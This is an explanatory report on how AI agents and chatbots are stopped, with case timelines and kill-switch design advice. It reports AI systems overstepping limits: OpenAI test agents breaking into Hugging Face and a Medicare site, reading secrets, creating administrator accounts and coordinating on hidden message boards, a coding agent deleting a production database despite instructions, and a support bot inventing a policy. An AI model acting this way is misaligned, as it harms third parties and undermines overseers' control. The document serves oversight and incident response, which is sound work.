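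Older rules already require some companies to have a kill switch. If an EU investment firm let an agent place orders on an exchange without a person deciding each one, the EU's kill-functionality rule for trading firms would apply to the firm, whoever had built the agent.

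## How quickly, and how completely, were failing customer-service chatbots switched off?

A right to stop an agent does little good unless someone notices the fault and uses the switch. Customer-service chatbots provide the best public evidence of how long each step takes, because annoyed customers post screenshots and companies then have to respond.

The table below separates two delays. The delay from harm to notice runs from the first known harm until the operator learns of it. The delay from notice to shutdown runs from then until the bot, or its faulty part, is off. Few operators say when they learned of a fault, so the table uses the date of the first publicity when they don't.

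| Chatbot | First known harm | First publicity | Switched off | Harm to notice | Notice to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's support assistant | About 17 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 or shortly before | 31 May, according to Meta | About 44 days | Less than a day |
| Woolworths' Olive | Unknown | By early March 2026 | One script, by early March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor's support bot | 14 April 2025 | The same week | No shutdown announced | Three days at most | No known shutdown |
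| New York City's MyCity | Unknown; the bot launched in October 2023 | March 2024 | By 4 February 2026 | Up to five months | About 22 months |
| DPD | 18 January 2024 | 18 January 2024 | Probably by 19 January | About a day at most | About a day at most |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville | Mid-December 2023 | Weekend of 16–17 December | By 18 December | Unknown, probably short | About a day |
| NEDA's Tessa | Unknown | Screenshots in May 2023 | By 30 May 2023 | Perhaps weeks | Less than a day |
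| Air Canada | November 2022 | By February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Instagram: 44 days to notice, one to stop

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI assistant for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to e-mail a password-reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug in a separate piece of code kept the system from properly checking whether the e-mail address receiving the link belonged to the account. An attacker could therefore have a link for somebody else's account sent to his own address, reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

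According to Meta's filing in Maine, reported by Gizmodo, the breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how, that weekend, attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official, and instructions for the trick spread on the messaging service Telegram. Telegram users may have known about the flaw since March, when they were already discussing it, according to a finding by the news site 404 Media cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

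Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, so almost all of the delay came before it noticed them. The filing counts 20,225 affected people, as reported by Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. That is an average of about 460 a day:

```
17 April to 31 May = 44 days
20,225 ÷ 44        ≈ 460 people a day
```

The true number could be smaller because Meta counted some accounts whose rightful owners may have reset the password themselves, according to SecurityWeek. Most of the attacks may also have happened in the last few days, in which case noticing them a week earlier would have protected most of the victims.

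A circuit breaker would have suited this fault unusually well. No reset link should go to an address that isn't on the account, so the breaker could have tripped on the first one, with no need to estimate a normal rate. It would have had to compare the addresses itself, because the existing check had failed.

Meta also cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced, so attackers could no longer use links obtained before the shutdown. It then required a security check before anyone could log in to a potentially affected account. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, users reported further hijackings after Meta declared the problem resolved, and some claimed that it had removed only a button. Those claims are unverified. Meta promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back.

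### Three bots that went off within about a day

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people seeking help. Researchers had designed it to help prevent eating disorders, but it began giving weight-loss advice after somebody added AI features, according to Michigan Public (2023). On Monday 29 May 2023, an Instagram user said Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA said on Tuesday that it had learned of the problem the night before and had taken Tessa down, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*.

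NEDA therefore acted within a day of learning of the problem. But PSL Hub's *USA*, a news summary on a patient-safety site, says that users had been posting screenshots "in recent weeks". If so, NEDA took much longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. If staff had read a sample of Tessa's conversations each week, they might well have found the advice first.

The Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, rented its website's chatbot from Fullpath. In December 2023, visitors discovered that it would write computer code for them. According to Futurism, one visitor persuaded it to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to call this a legally binding offer, which it wasn't. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an alert on Slack that Sunday. A post from the next day,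 which Zeus News reproduces, says that the bot was already offline.

Horwitz said that people had been trying to make the bot misbehave "for hours", and The Autopian put the number of attempts that weekend at more than 3,000. Most of the attempts failed. Both delays seem to have been short, but it's impossible to tell which was longer without the time of the first successful attempt.

The parcel company DPD suffered mostly embarrassment when Ashley Beauchamp, a customer looking for a missing parcel, got its chatbot to swear at him and call DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world". HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reproduces his post of 18 January 2024. DPD blamed a system update from "yesterday" and said it had "immediately disabled" the AI element, according to Fortune (2024). The incident record in OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism*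 (2024) is dated 19 January, which suggests that noticing the problem and switching off the AI together took no more than about a day. DPD didn't say what time it did either, so it is unclear which took longer.

### Why New York kept its bot for 22 months

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The City (2024), a local news site. In March 2024, reporters from The City and The Markup published tests in which the bot gave illegal advice. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash. It also suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

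The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, acknowledged the problems but argued that the bot needed real-world experience to improve. He said the city would find and fix the faults, and predicted that it would end up with "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. It later improved some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would take, and made visitors accept the bot's limitations before using it.

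Adams had a point about experience, since real users ask questions that testers don't think of. But the city could have collected those questions from its own staff or a few volunteers who knew that the answers might be wrong. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The warning didn't solve the problem either, because a business owner who follows it still has to search the 2,000 pages that the bot was meant to save them from searching.

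The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published in December 2025, found that the bot still appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. The technology office disagreed with all of the audit's recommendations and changed nothing in response, according to a summary from the New York City Comptroller (2025).

Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor of New York City on 1 January 2026. On 28 January, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, he called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the reporters' articles and suggested cutting the bot to save money. By 4 February it was gone, and a notice on its page read that the "beta test has ended".

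The shutdown took at most a week after the mayor announced the decision, so a faster switch would have saved at most a week. Nearly all of the 22 months passed before anyone with the authority to close the bot decided to do so. Incentives probably contributed to the delay, since a business owner who followed the bot's advice risked the fine, while the city paid only to keep the bot running. Mamdani could also close it without admitting a mistake of his own.

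### Correcting the answer and keeping the bot

On Monday 14 April 2025, a customer of the coding tool Cursor wrote to its support address to ask why he kept being logged out when he switched computers. "Sam", an AI bot, replied that this was expected under a new policy, which did not exist. Other users complained and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) shows that Cursor had apologised by Thursday. eWeek quotes its co-founder Michael Truell as writing on Reddit, "We have no such policy".

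Cursor doesn't appear to have switched Sam off. Truell said the company had refunded the customer, now labelled AI replies, and still used AI as a first filter for support e-mails. A label warns customers that a reply may be wrong, but it doesn't stop the bot from inventing another policy. Limiting Sam to drafting replies would have given employees a chance to catch an invented policy before it was sent.

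In November 2022, a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the ruling as a warning to other businesses. Air Canada doesn't seem to have announced when it learned of the error or whether it took the bot down because of it. Removing the bot wouldn't have settled this customer's claim, because he had already relied on the answer. After a shutdown, an operator therefore also needs to search the logs for people who received the same wrong answer and give them the right one.

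The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths made the narrowest change, removing some lines from its assistant, Olive. Customers had complained that Olive rambled about its mother when they gave their dates of birth. Antena 3's *Asistentul AI al unui magazin online a început să le povestească oamenilor* reports that Woolworths told the news agency AFP that an employee had written the lines several years earlier and that it had recently removed them. It had removed them by about 4 March 2026, when Perishable News' *Supermarket Giant Reins in AI Assistant Claiming to be Human* (2026) appeared. If Woolworths had blamed the AI and replaced it with scripted chat, it might have kept the lines that upset people.

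### What could go off separately

How much a company switched off depended heavily on how it had built the bot into its service.

| Chatbot | What went off | What stayed on | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's support assistant | The assistant, its password-reset function and outstanding links | Other ways to recover an account | Meta |
| Woolworths' Olive | One set of scripted lines | The rest of the assistant | Woolworths |
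| Cursor's support bot | Nothing announced | AI replies, now with a label | Cursor |
| MyCity | The whole chatbot | The city's website | The city government |
| DPD | The AI element | Human customer service and apparently the rest of the chat | DPD |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville | The bot on one dealership's site | Bots at other dealerships, with tighter limits | Fullpath, the vendor |
| NEDA's Tessa | The chatbot program | Other resources, but soon no live helpline | NEDA |
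| Air Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

DPD had the easiest decision. According to its statement in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, it had added AI to a chat service that customers could use alongside human staff. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* describes a partial shutdown. Customers could still reach a person, although DPD didn't say how long the queue became.

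According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Eating disorder hotline gets rid of AI chatbot for giving 'harmful' advice*, NEDA had planned to replace its helpline workers with Tessa on 1 June, two days after the takedown. So turning Tessa off left people with whatever other resources NEDA could point them to. This still seems the right choice, since no answer is better than diet advice for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA might have kept a service running if it had saved a version of Tessa from before the AI features and could switch back to it.

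A company that expects to need a kill switch should therefore keep another support channel open, with enough staff to handle at least the urgent requests. If it has already dismissed those staff, it will be tempted to leave a faulty bot running.

In the Chevrolet case, the vendor, Fullpath, supplied bots to hundreds of dealerships. It removed the one in Watsonville, where the crowd had gathered, and only restricted others. When The Autopian tested the bots about a day after the first reports, they refused questions unrelated to cars. This restriction would have stopped people from using the bots to write code, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the $1 Tahoe offer, because the bot had to handle offers to buy cars.

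### Why these cases can't give a typical shutdown time

Eight cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they aren't a random sample. A bot that swears at customers is more likely to be reported than one that misstates a returns policy, which may run unnoticed for years. The public cases probably also make companies look quicker to act than they usually are, because publicity gives a company a strong reason to hurry, although the MyCity case shows that it doesn't always lead to a quick shutdown.

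Some of the publicity about failing chatbots is false. In 2026, posts with more than a million views claimed that McDonald's support bot would write computer code. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that an internal investigation found no evidence of this, according to a person familiar with it. Chipotle said that a similar post about its bot was Photoshopped and that the bot couldn't write code. A company should check its own logs when such a post appears, but if the alleged fault could hurt people, it makes sense to switch off the affected part before checking.

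Most of the evidence about timing comes from the operators' own statements. DPD's "immediately" could mean ten minutes after Beauchamp's post or the following morning. NEDA's account starts when the charity says it learned of the problem, which might be later than the first complaint. The better evidence comes from outsiders who checked, as The Autopian did with Fullpath's bots and The Markup did with MyCity's web page.

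Also, most of these bots only answered questions. Instagram's assistant was the clear exception, since it could trigger a password reset, and its fault affected thousands of accounts before Meta noticed. A shutdown within a day is reasonably quick for a bot that gives bad advice, but the retailer's runaway refund agent would pay out about $6.9 million in that time.

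## Why did some shutdowns of acting agents come too late?

Meta switched off Instagram's support assistant within a day of noticing the attacks, but they had already gone on for about 44 days. Where the time goes matters even more for an agent that acts all day without anyone prompting it. *Stop latency* is the time from an agent's first harmful action to its last side effect after the stop. It has five parts:

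1. Detecting: a person or a monitoring program notices that something is wrong.
2. Attributing: staff work out which agent is responsible.
3. Deciding: somebody with the authority to stop the agent orders the stop.
4. Propagating: the order reaches every copy of the agent and every checkpoint that has to enforce it.
5. Ending in-flight work: actions already under way finish or fail.

If the agent does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is roughly that rate multiplied by the sum of the five parts. A minute saved in one part is worth as much as a minute saved in any other, so it makes sense to start with the longest. Suppose the retailer's agent pays one wrong $80 refund every five minutes, and the accounts department takes three days to notice:

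```
harm per hour = 12 refunds × $80 = $960

detecting                72.0 hours
attributing               2.0
deciding                  1.0
propagating               0.5
ending in-flight work     0.1
total                    75.6 hours × $960 = $72,576

instant propagation:     75.1 hours × $960 = $72,096
detection in one day:    27.6 hours × $960 = $26,496
```

A stop button that worked instantly would save the retailer $480, while noticing the fault after one day would save $46,080. The button's speed matters much more if the agent pays $80 every second, because a shutdown that takes half an hour to propagate then costs $144,000.

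The parts can also overlap, since staff with a broad enough switch can stop the agents before they know which one is responsible.

### OpenAI's eight days

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July. These were research models under test, not a company's production agents, and OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The people who had to stop them still faced the same five steps. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these times in UTC:

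```
11 July, 04:38   first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data
13 July          last day of the intrusion into Hugging Face
19 July, 12:03   alert at OpenAI                        199 hours after the leak
19 July, 17:37   staff begin to stop the test runs      5.5 hours after the alert
```

Detection took about 97% of those 205 hours. Even an instant stop on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier. It would have helped OpenAI, because by then agents were intruding on the company's own research systems. In the five and a half hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. One agent solved its test problem three minutes before staff began ending the runs.

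OpenAI needed another day to connect its agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. By then OpenAI had begun ending the runs, because that only required knowing which test the alert came from.

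### The earlier warnings

Calling the whole 199 hours a detection delay is arguably too generous. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool had warned OpenAI of suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the same hacking test and saw that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server. The on-call staff advised no need to stop the run. The alert was presumably easier to dismiss because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

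The agents then overloaded that server, and it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and blocked the weakness they had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet from the rebuilt system.

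According to OpenAI, the tests resumed before the leaders responsible for incident response knew about the message board or understood why the agents' communication mattered. Staff had repaired the server but hadn't changed the model. It had gone through training during the weeks when agents were using the server to communicate, and its agents set up a new message board on 8 July. If OpenAI had also required an explanation of the agents' behaviour before the restart, the tests might well have stayed off through the days when the break-in took place.

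OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and says this would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own tool with hindsight. A day's warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on call on 27 June had two weeks in which to act.

A new rule for deciding when to pause an activity may therefore matter more. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to deliver alerts within 30 minutes, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July, the runs could have stopped about an hour after the alert instead of five and a half hours after it. The suspicious activity on 27 June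 was real, so the rule would apparently have required a pause, but only if somebody had rated the alert as severe.

### Ten days of wider and wider stops

Once OpenAI's staff started stopping things, they kept finding more to stop.

| Date in July | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What it had not yet stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 19, from 17:37 | Active runs of the hacking test | New runs, and whatever the agents had left behind |
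| 20, first hours | Six groups of running programs and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and 311 storage areas used for messages | Other work with the same family of models |
| 20, later | All further runs of the test, and at first all outbound network access from that research environment | Other work with the same family of models |
| By 23 | All work with the model family, according to internal reports | One overlooked version |
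| 25 | All training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it | The overlooked version |
| 29 | The overlooked version | Nothing further that OpenAI has disclosed |

The first stop covered one test, and later stops covered a research environment and then a family of models. This order is natural when people are still learning what went wrong, but it leaves the wider danger in place longest. These systems had already broken into another company, so stopping the whole family on 20 July would have been safer. That would have interrupted unrelated research, but OpenAI interrupted it anyway a few days later.

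The removals on 20 July were necessary because ending a run doesn't delete what its agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents in a new run had found and used material from earlier runs. When stopping a run, an operator also has to remove such leftovers, particularly accounts and keys, or the next agent may use them.

The overlooked version was a *checkpoint*, a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which may explain why staff missed it for six days after the rest of the family was reported shut down. A search for running agents based on their activity will find the least active ones last. The shop could easily overlook an agent too, such as a copy of the refund agent on a test server with a working payment key.

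OpenAI doesn't explain how it could stop training and using the main model on 25 July if all work with that model's family had ended by 23 July. Perhaps the reports on 23 July were premature, or the later order covered models that staff hadn't counted as part of the family. Either way, checking what is still running provides stronger evidence than a report that everything is off. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. With that tool, staff might have needed one order instead of a ten-day search, if its list had included the quiet checkpoint.

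### Medicare: 58 days to notice, 26 to tell

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to review what its agents had done in earlier tests and training. In mid-August, the review found an intrusion that nobody had noticed. On 18 June, a research model had gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The government and OpenAI both say they have no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

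OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. If "mid-August" means about the 15th, OpenAI took 58 days to notice the intrusion and another 26 to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had wanted to finish investigating first so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The response to the notice was also slow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, reports that OpenAI e-mailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Somebody read the message on 11 September. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, informed the country's cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later.

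By August there was probably no agent left to stop, since a test from June would normally have ended long before. But the Australian agencies could have used the time to check the files the agent had written and look for damage elsewhere. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that three other government health-related websites may have been affected. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. That was a fair question, because a website's owner is often better placed to notice an intruder than the company running the agent.

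An operator whose agent acts on other organisations' systems should notify those organisations as part of stopping it, because even after the agent has stopped, only they can cancel a stolen password or remove a planted file. A two-line warning in August to a security team that answers at night would have been far more useful than five paragraphs to a general inbox in September.

### Google Cloud: a switch prepared in advance

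When Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025, Google detected the failure within two minutes. No AI agent was involved, but the outage is a useful measure of how long the steps after detection take an experienced team that already has an off switch in its code.

Google runs a program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. On 29 May, engineers added a feature to that program, along with what Google calls a "red-button" to turn it off. The feature had a bug that showed itself only on 12 June, when a policy update arrived with some fields left blank. The update spread around the world within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a business customer, reproduces Google's incident report, which gives these times from the start of the outage:

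```
within 2 minutes     engineers are investigating
within 10 minutes    they know the cause and are putting the red button in place
about 25 minutes     the red button is ready to roll out
within 40 minutes    the rollout is complete, and regions begin to recover
```

Google's red button had existed for two weeks, but engineers still needed about 15 minutes to prepare it and up to 15 more to roll it out. The bad update had spread just as far in seconds. Google has since promised to roll out such updates gradually, which will give staff time to catch a bad one. For an AI agent, it is probably best to roll out changes slowly but have a stop that takes effect quickly.

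Recovery took much longer than the stop. In Google's largest regions, the restarted programs all used the same database at once and overloaded it, so engineers had to hold some of them back. Google (2025) put recovery in most regions at about two hours and the whole outage at three in its preliminary report. GitLab's software-development service, which runs partly on Google Cloud, was disrupted for two hours and 56 minutes, according to the company's *Incident Review* (2025). Some Google products were still clearing backlogs or returning errors more than five hours after the outage began, according to status updates copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

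A company that has paused thousands of agent tasks could cause the same rush by resuming them all at once. Releasing them in small batches, with a random delay before each retry, would be better. Google says its program lacked such a delay.

The outage also took down Google's own status page, so its first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they couldn't tell what had failed. The red button could only turn the feature off everywhere after it had failed. Google said in its report that a feature flag would have caught the bug in testing, because engineers would have turned the feature on region by region, starting with internal projects.

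### PocketOS: one request

A 40-minute response like Google's would be too slow to stop an agent that does all of its damage in a single request. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

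By his account, the Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

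Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent one valid deletion request, which Railway's system carried out at once. Only Crane gives the figure of nine seconds, but in both accounts a person had no time to step in.

The two accounts differ on how much was lost. Crane wrote his post just over 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed the backups were gone too. He had restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning the car-rental firms faced customers whose bookings they couldn't find. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway has since recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller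 than Crane's widely shared post suggests.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens carry full permissions, while Railway replies that narrower ones existed but that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, other operators have reason to check what a token can do before leaving it where an agent can read it.

A single action caused the harm, so multiplying rate by time doesn't help here. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but there was no second deletion to prevent. A circuit breaker that counted deletions would have let the first one through. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but it ran one anyway.

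Only a limit set before the request could have helped. The deletion would have failed if the token had been restricted to web addresses, or if a person had to confirm each deletion through a channel the agent couldn't use, such as a text message. Railway could also have delayed the deletion. It already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but didn't apply this delay to requests from programs.

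The same gap had caused another Railway customer to lose data on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains that the 48-hour delay applies only to deletions made through the website. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to deletions requested by programs and announced the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026).

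The delay gives people two days to notice damage that happens too fast for anyone to stop. That would have been plenty for PocketOS, whose software broke at once. It might not be enough for a file that nobody opens until the end of the month, and it would have been far too short if the owner had taken as long to notice as OpenAI did in July. An operator who can set the delay should base it on how long staff would take to notice that the particular data was missing, and pay for the extra storage.

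## Do the switches still work when they are needed?

Some of Railway's customers didn't know that its 48-hour delay excluded deletions by programs until they lost data. A kill switch can have a similar gap for years, because an unused switch looks the same whether or not it works. Customers complain within hours if the shop's refund tool breaks, but nobody notices a broken refund switch until staff need it.

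### How an unused switch decays

A switch can stop working even though nobody touches it, because the software and the staff around it keep changing.

| What changes | Why the switch then fails | How staff could find out in time |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer adds a tool | The new tool reaches the payment company without passing the check | Compare the list of tools with the list of switches at every release |
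| Somebody renames the flag | The program requests the old name, finds nothing and uses its fallback value | Send an alert whenever a program requests a flag that doesn't exist |
| Somebody reuses the flag | Changing it now affects something else, or starts old code | Give every new flag a new name |
| A team closes the queue that the flag sends customers to | Customers land in a queue that nobody reads | Follow a test request until a person answers it |
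| The program stores the flag's value and stops refreshing it | The program keeps reading "on" after staff have chosen "off" | Log the value and its age at every refund |
| Employees leave or their logins expire | Nobody on duty can open the flag's page | Have everyone on the rota log in once a month |
| The flag service shares a network or login system with the agent | One outage disables both | Cut a test copy of the agent off from the flag service |

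Cleaning up old code can also remove a switch. Most flags are temporary, so flag services list old ones as stale to help programmers find and delete them. A kill switch that nobody has needed for two years can easily end up on that list. Datadog advises marking kill switches as permanent, which keeps them off the list. This protects the flag, but a programmer could still delete the `if` check that reads it.

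Contact lists go out of date too. In 2018, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority noted in *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* that a trading firm's compliance staff must have contact with people who can cancel all unexecuted orders. With last year's phone list, staff may no longer be able to reach such people.

### Knight Capital: an old flag and no way to halt

Two well-documented failures show how this kind of decay causes damage. Both involved flags, forgotten code and staff who had to stop an automatic system quickly, though neither involved an AI agent.

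On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital traded by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a reused flag.

The flag had once turned on a feature called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop itself, but this did no harm for seven years because nobody ran it.

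In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers. On 1 August, those seven worked correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth, which still had the old code. While processing 212 customer orders, Power Peg sent out millions of smaller ones, which led to four million trades.

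Knight had an early warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the opening, senior staff could see shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but no procedure for halting this program if it malfunctioned, so technicians looked for the fault while orders kept going out. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, because the flag then started Power Peg on those as well.

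Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was much larger, averaging about $10 million a minute. Knight would probably have saved most of the money if it had disconnected the program within five minutes, even without knowing the cause.

The operator of an AI agent could repeat each of these mistakes. Restoring an older version of the software can change what a flag does, so staff should stop the agent first. A switch also has to work on every server, and a test on one of Knight's seven good servers would have missed the fault on the eighth. Knight had checked that its existing controls worked as intended, but that check couldn't show that the order program lacked an adequate stop.

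### Cloudflare: a switch that caused the outage

On 5 December 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network filters and delivers traffic for many websites. The company had experience with both the switch and the written procedure for using it, and its staff had followed that procedure.

To protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in widely used web software, Cloudflare staff were changing the company's firewall to examine more of each web request (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed it that day, so staff turned it off with the kill switch.

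The tool relied on an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules. Cloudflare had never used its kill switch on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the second set, but because of a bug that had been there for many years, later code still tried to collect that set's results. The code found none and failed, so visitors got an error page instead of the website.

```
08:47   staff apply the kill switch
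08:48   the change has reached the whole network
08:50   automatic alerts; Cloudflare declares an incident
09:11   staff reverse the change
09:12   all traffic is back to normal
```

The outage affected customers who used the older version of Cloudflare's software together with its standard rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) discusses the outage under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

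An agent's orchestrator could easily contain the same kind of bug. Suppose the shop's staff have turned off the refund tool several times without trouble, then turn off the order look-up for the first time. If a later step needs an order number and doesn't get one, the orchestrator may crash and end every conversation. The shop therefore has to test the switch on each kind of tool, because a switch that works for refunds may still fail for look-ups.

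The incident is also a reason to qualify the advice to make stops as fast as possible. A good switch should offer a gradual option too. Cloudflare was rolling out the firewall change gradually, but its kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. That speed is right for a runaway agent, but turning off an unneeded testing tool wasn't urgent, so staff could have tried it on a few servers first if the system had allowed that.

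Cloudflare has since promised gradual rollouts for such changes and better "break glass" access, which lets staff carry out critical operations when the usual tools have failed. It calls its wider repair programme "Code Orange: Fail Small".

### When the program can't reach the flag service

Cloudflare also plans to make more of its systems fail open. If a configuration file is corrupt, the system will go back to a version known to work or let traffic through unchecked, instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare expects some services to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

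An agent's operator has to make the same choice for every tool. Suppose the larger retailer's program can't reach its flag service for an hour. If the refund tool fails closed, employees have to handle 120 refunds by hand. If it fails open, refunds continue, but staff can't use that switch to stop a runaway. With staff costs of $30 an hour, the comparison looks like this:

```
fail closed:  120 refunds × 5 minutes = 10 hours of work × $30 = $300
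fail open:    chance of a runaway in that hour × $288,000
break-even:   $300 ÷ $288,000 ≈ 0.1%
```

A retailer that expects one runaway a year has only about a 0.01% chance of one starting in any particular hour. By this calculation, failing open is cheaper if outages and runaways are independent. But they may well have the same cause. A bad update can disable the flag service and make the agent malfunction at the same time, or an attacker may take down the flag service before causing a runaway. If an outage makes a runaway ten times as likely, failing open and failing closed cost about the same.

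A circuit breaker that doesn't depend on the flag service and trips at 30 refunds limits a fast runaway to about $2,400. With that breaker, failing closed is worthwhile only if the chance of a runaway is above 12%, so the retailer can reasonably let refunds fail open. A tool that deletes data should fail closed, because a breaker doesn't help when the first deletion may do all the damage. A bank's agent that blocks stolen cards should fail open, because every hour without it costs customers money.

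Fallback values have a more dangerous flaw. Suppose staff have turned refunds off, and the program then restarts while the flag service is down. If it has no stored copy of the flag, it uses the fallback that Datadog recommends, "true", and begins paying refunds again. The program should therefore save the last value it received and treat "off" and "on" differently:

```
if the flag service answers:                   save the value and use it
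else if the last saved value is "off":         stay off
else if "on" was saved under 5 minutes ago:    stay on
else:                                          use this tool's fallback
```

An "off" then lasts through an outage of any length until somebody turns the tool back on, and a brief connection fault doesn't interrupt refunds. The value has to be saved on a disk that survives a restart.

### How likely is an untested switch to fail?

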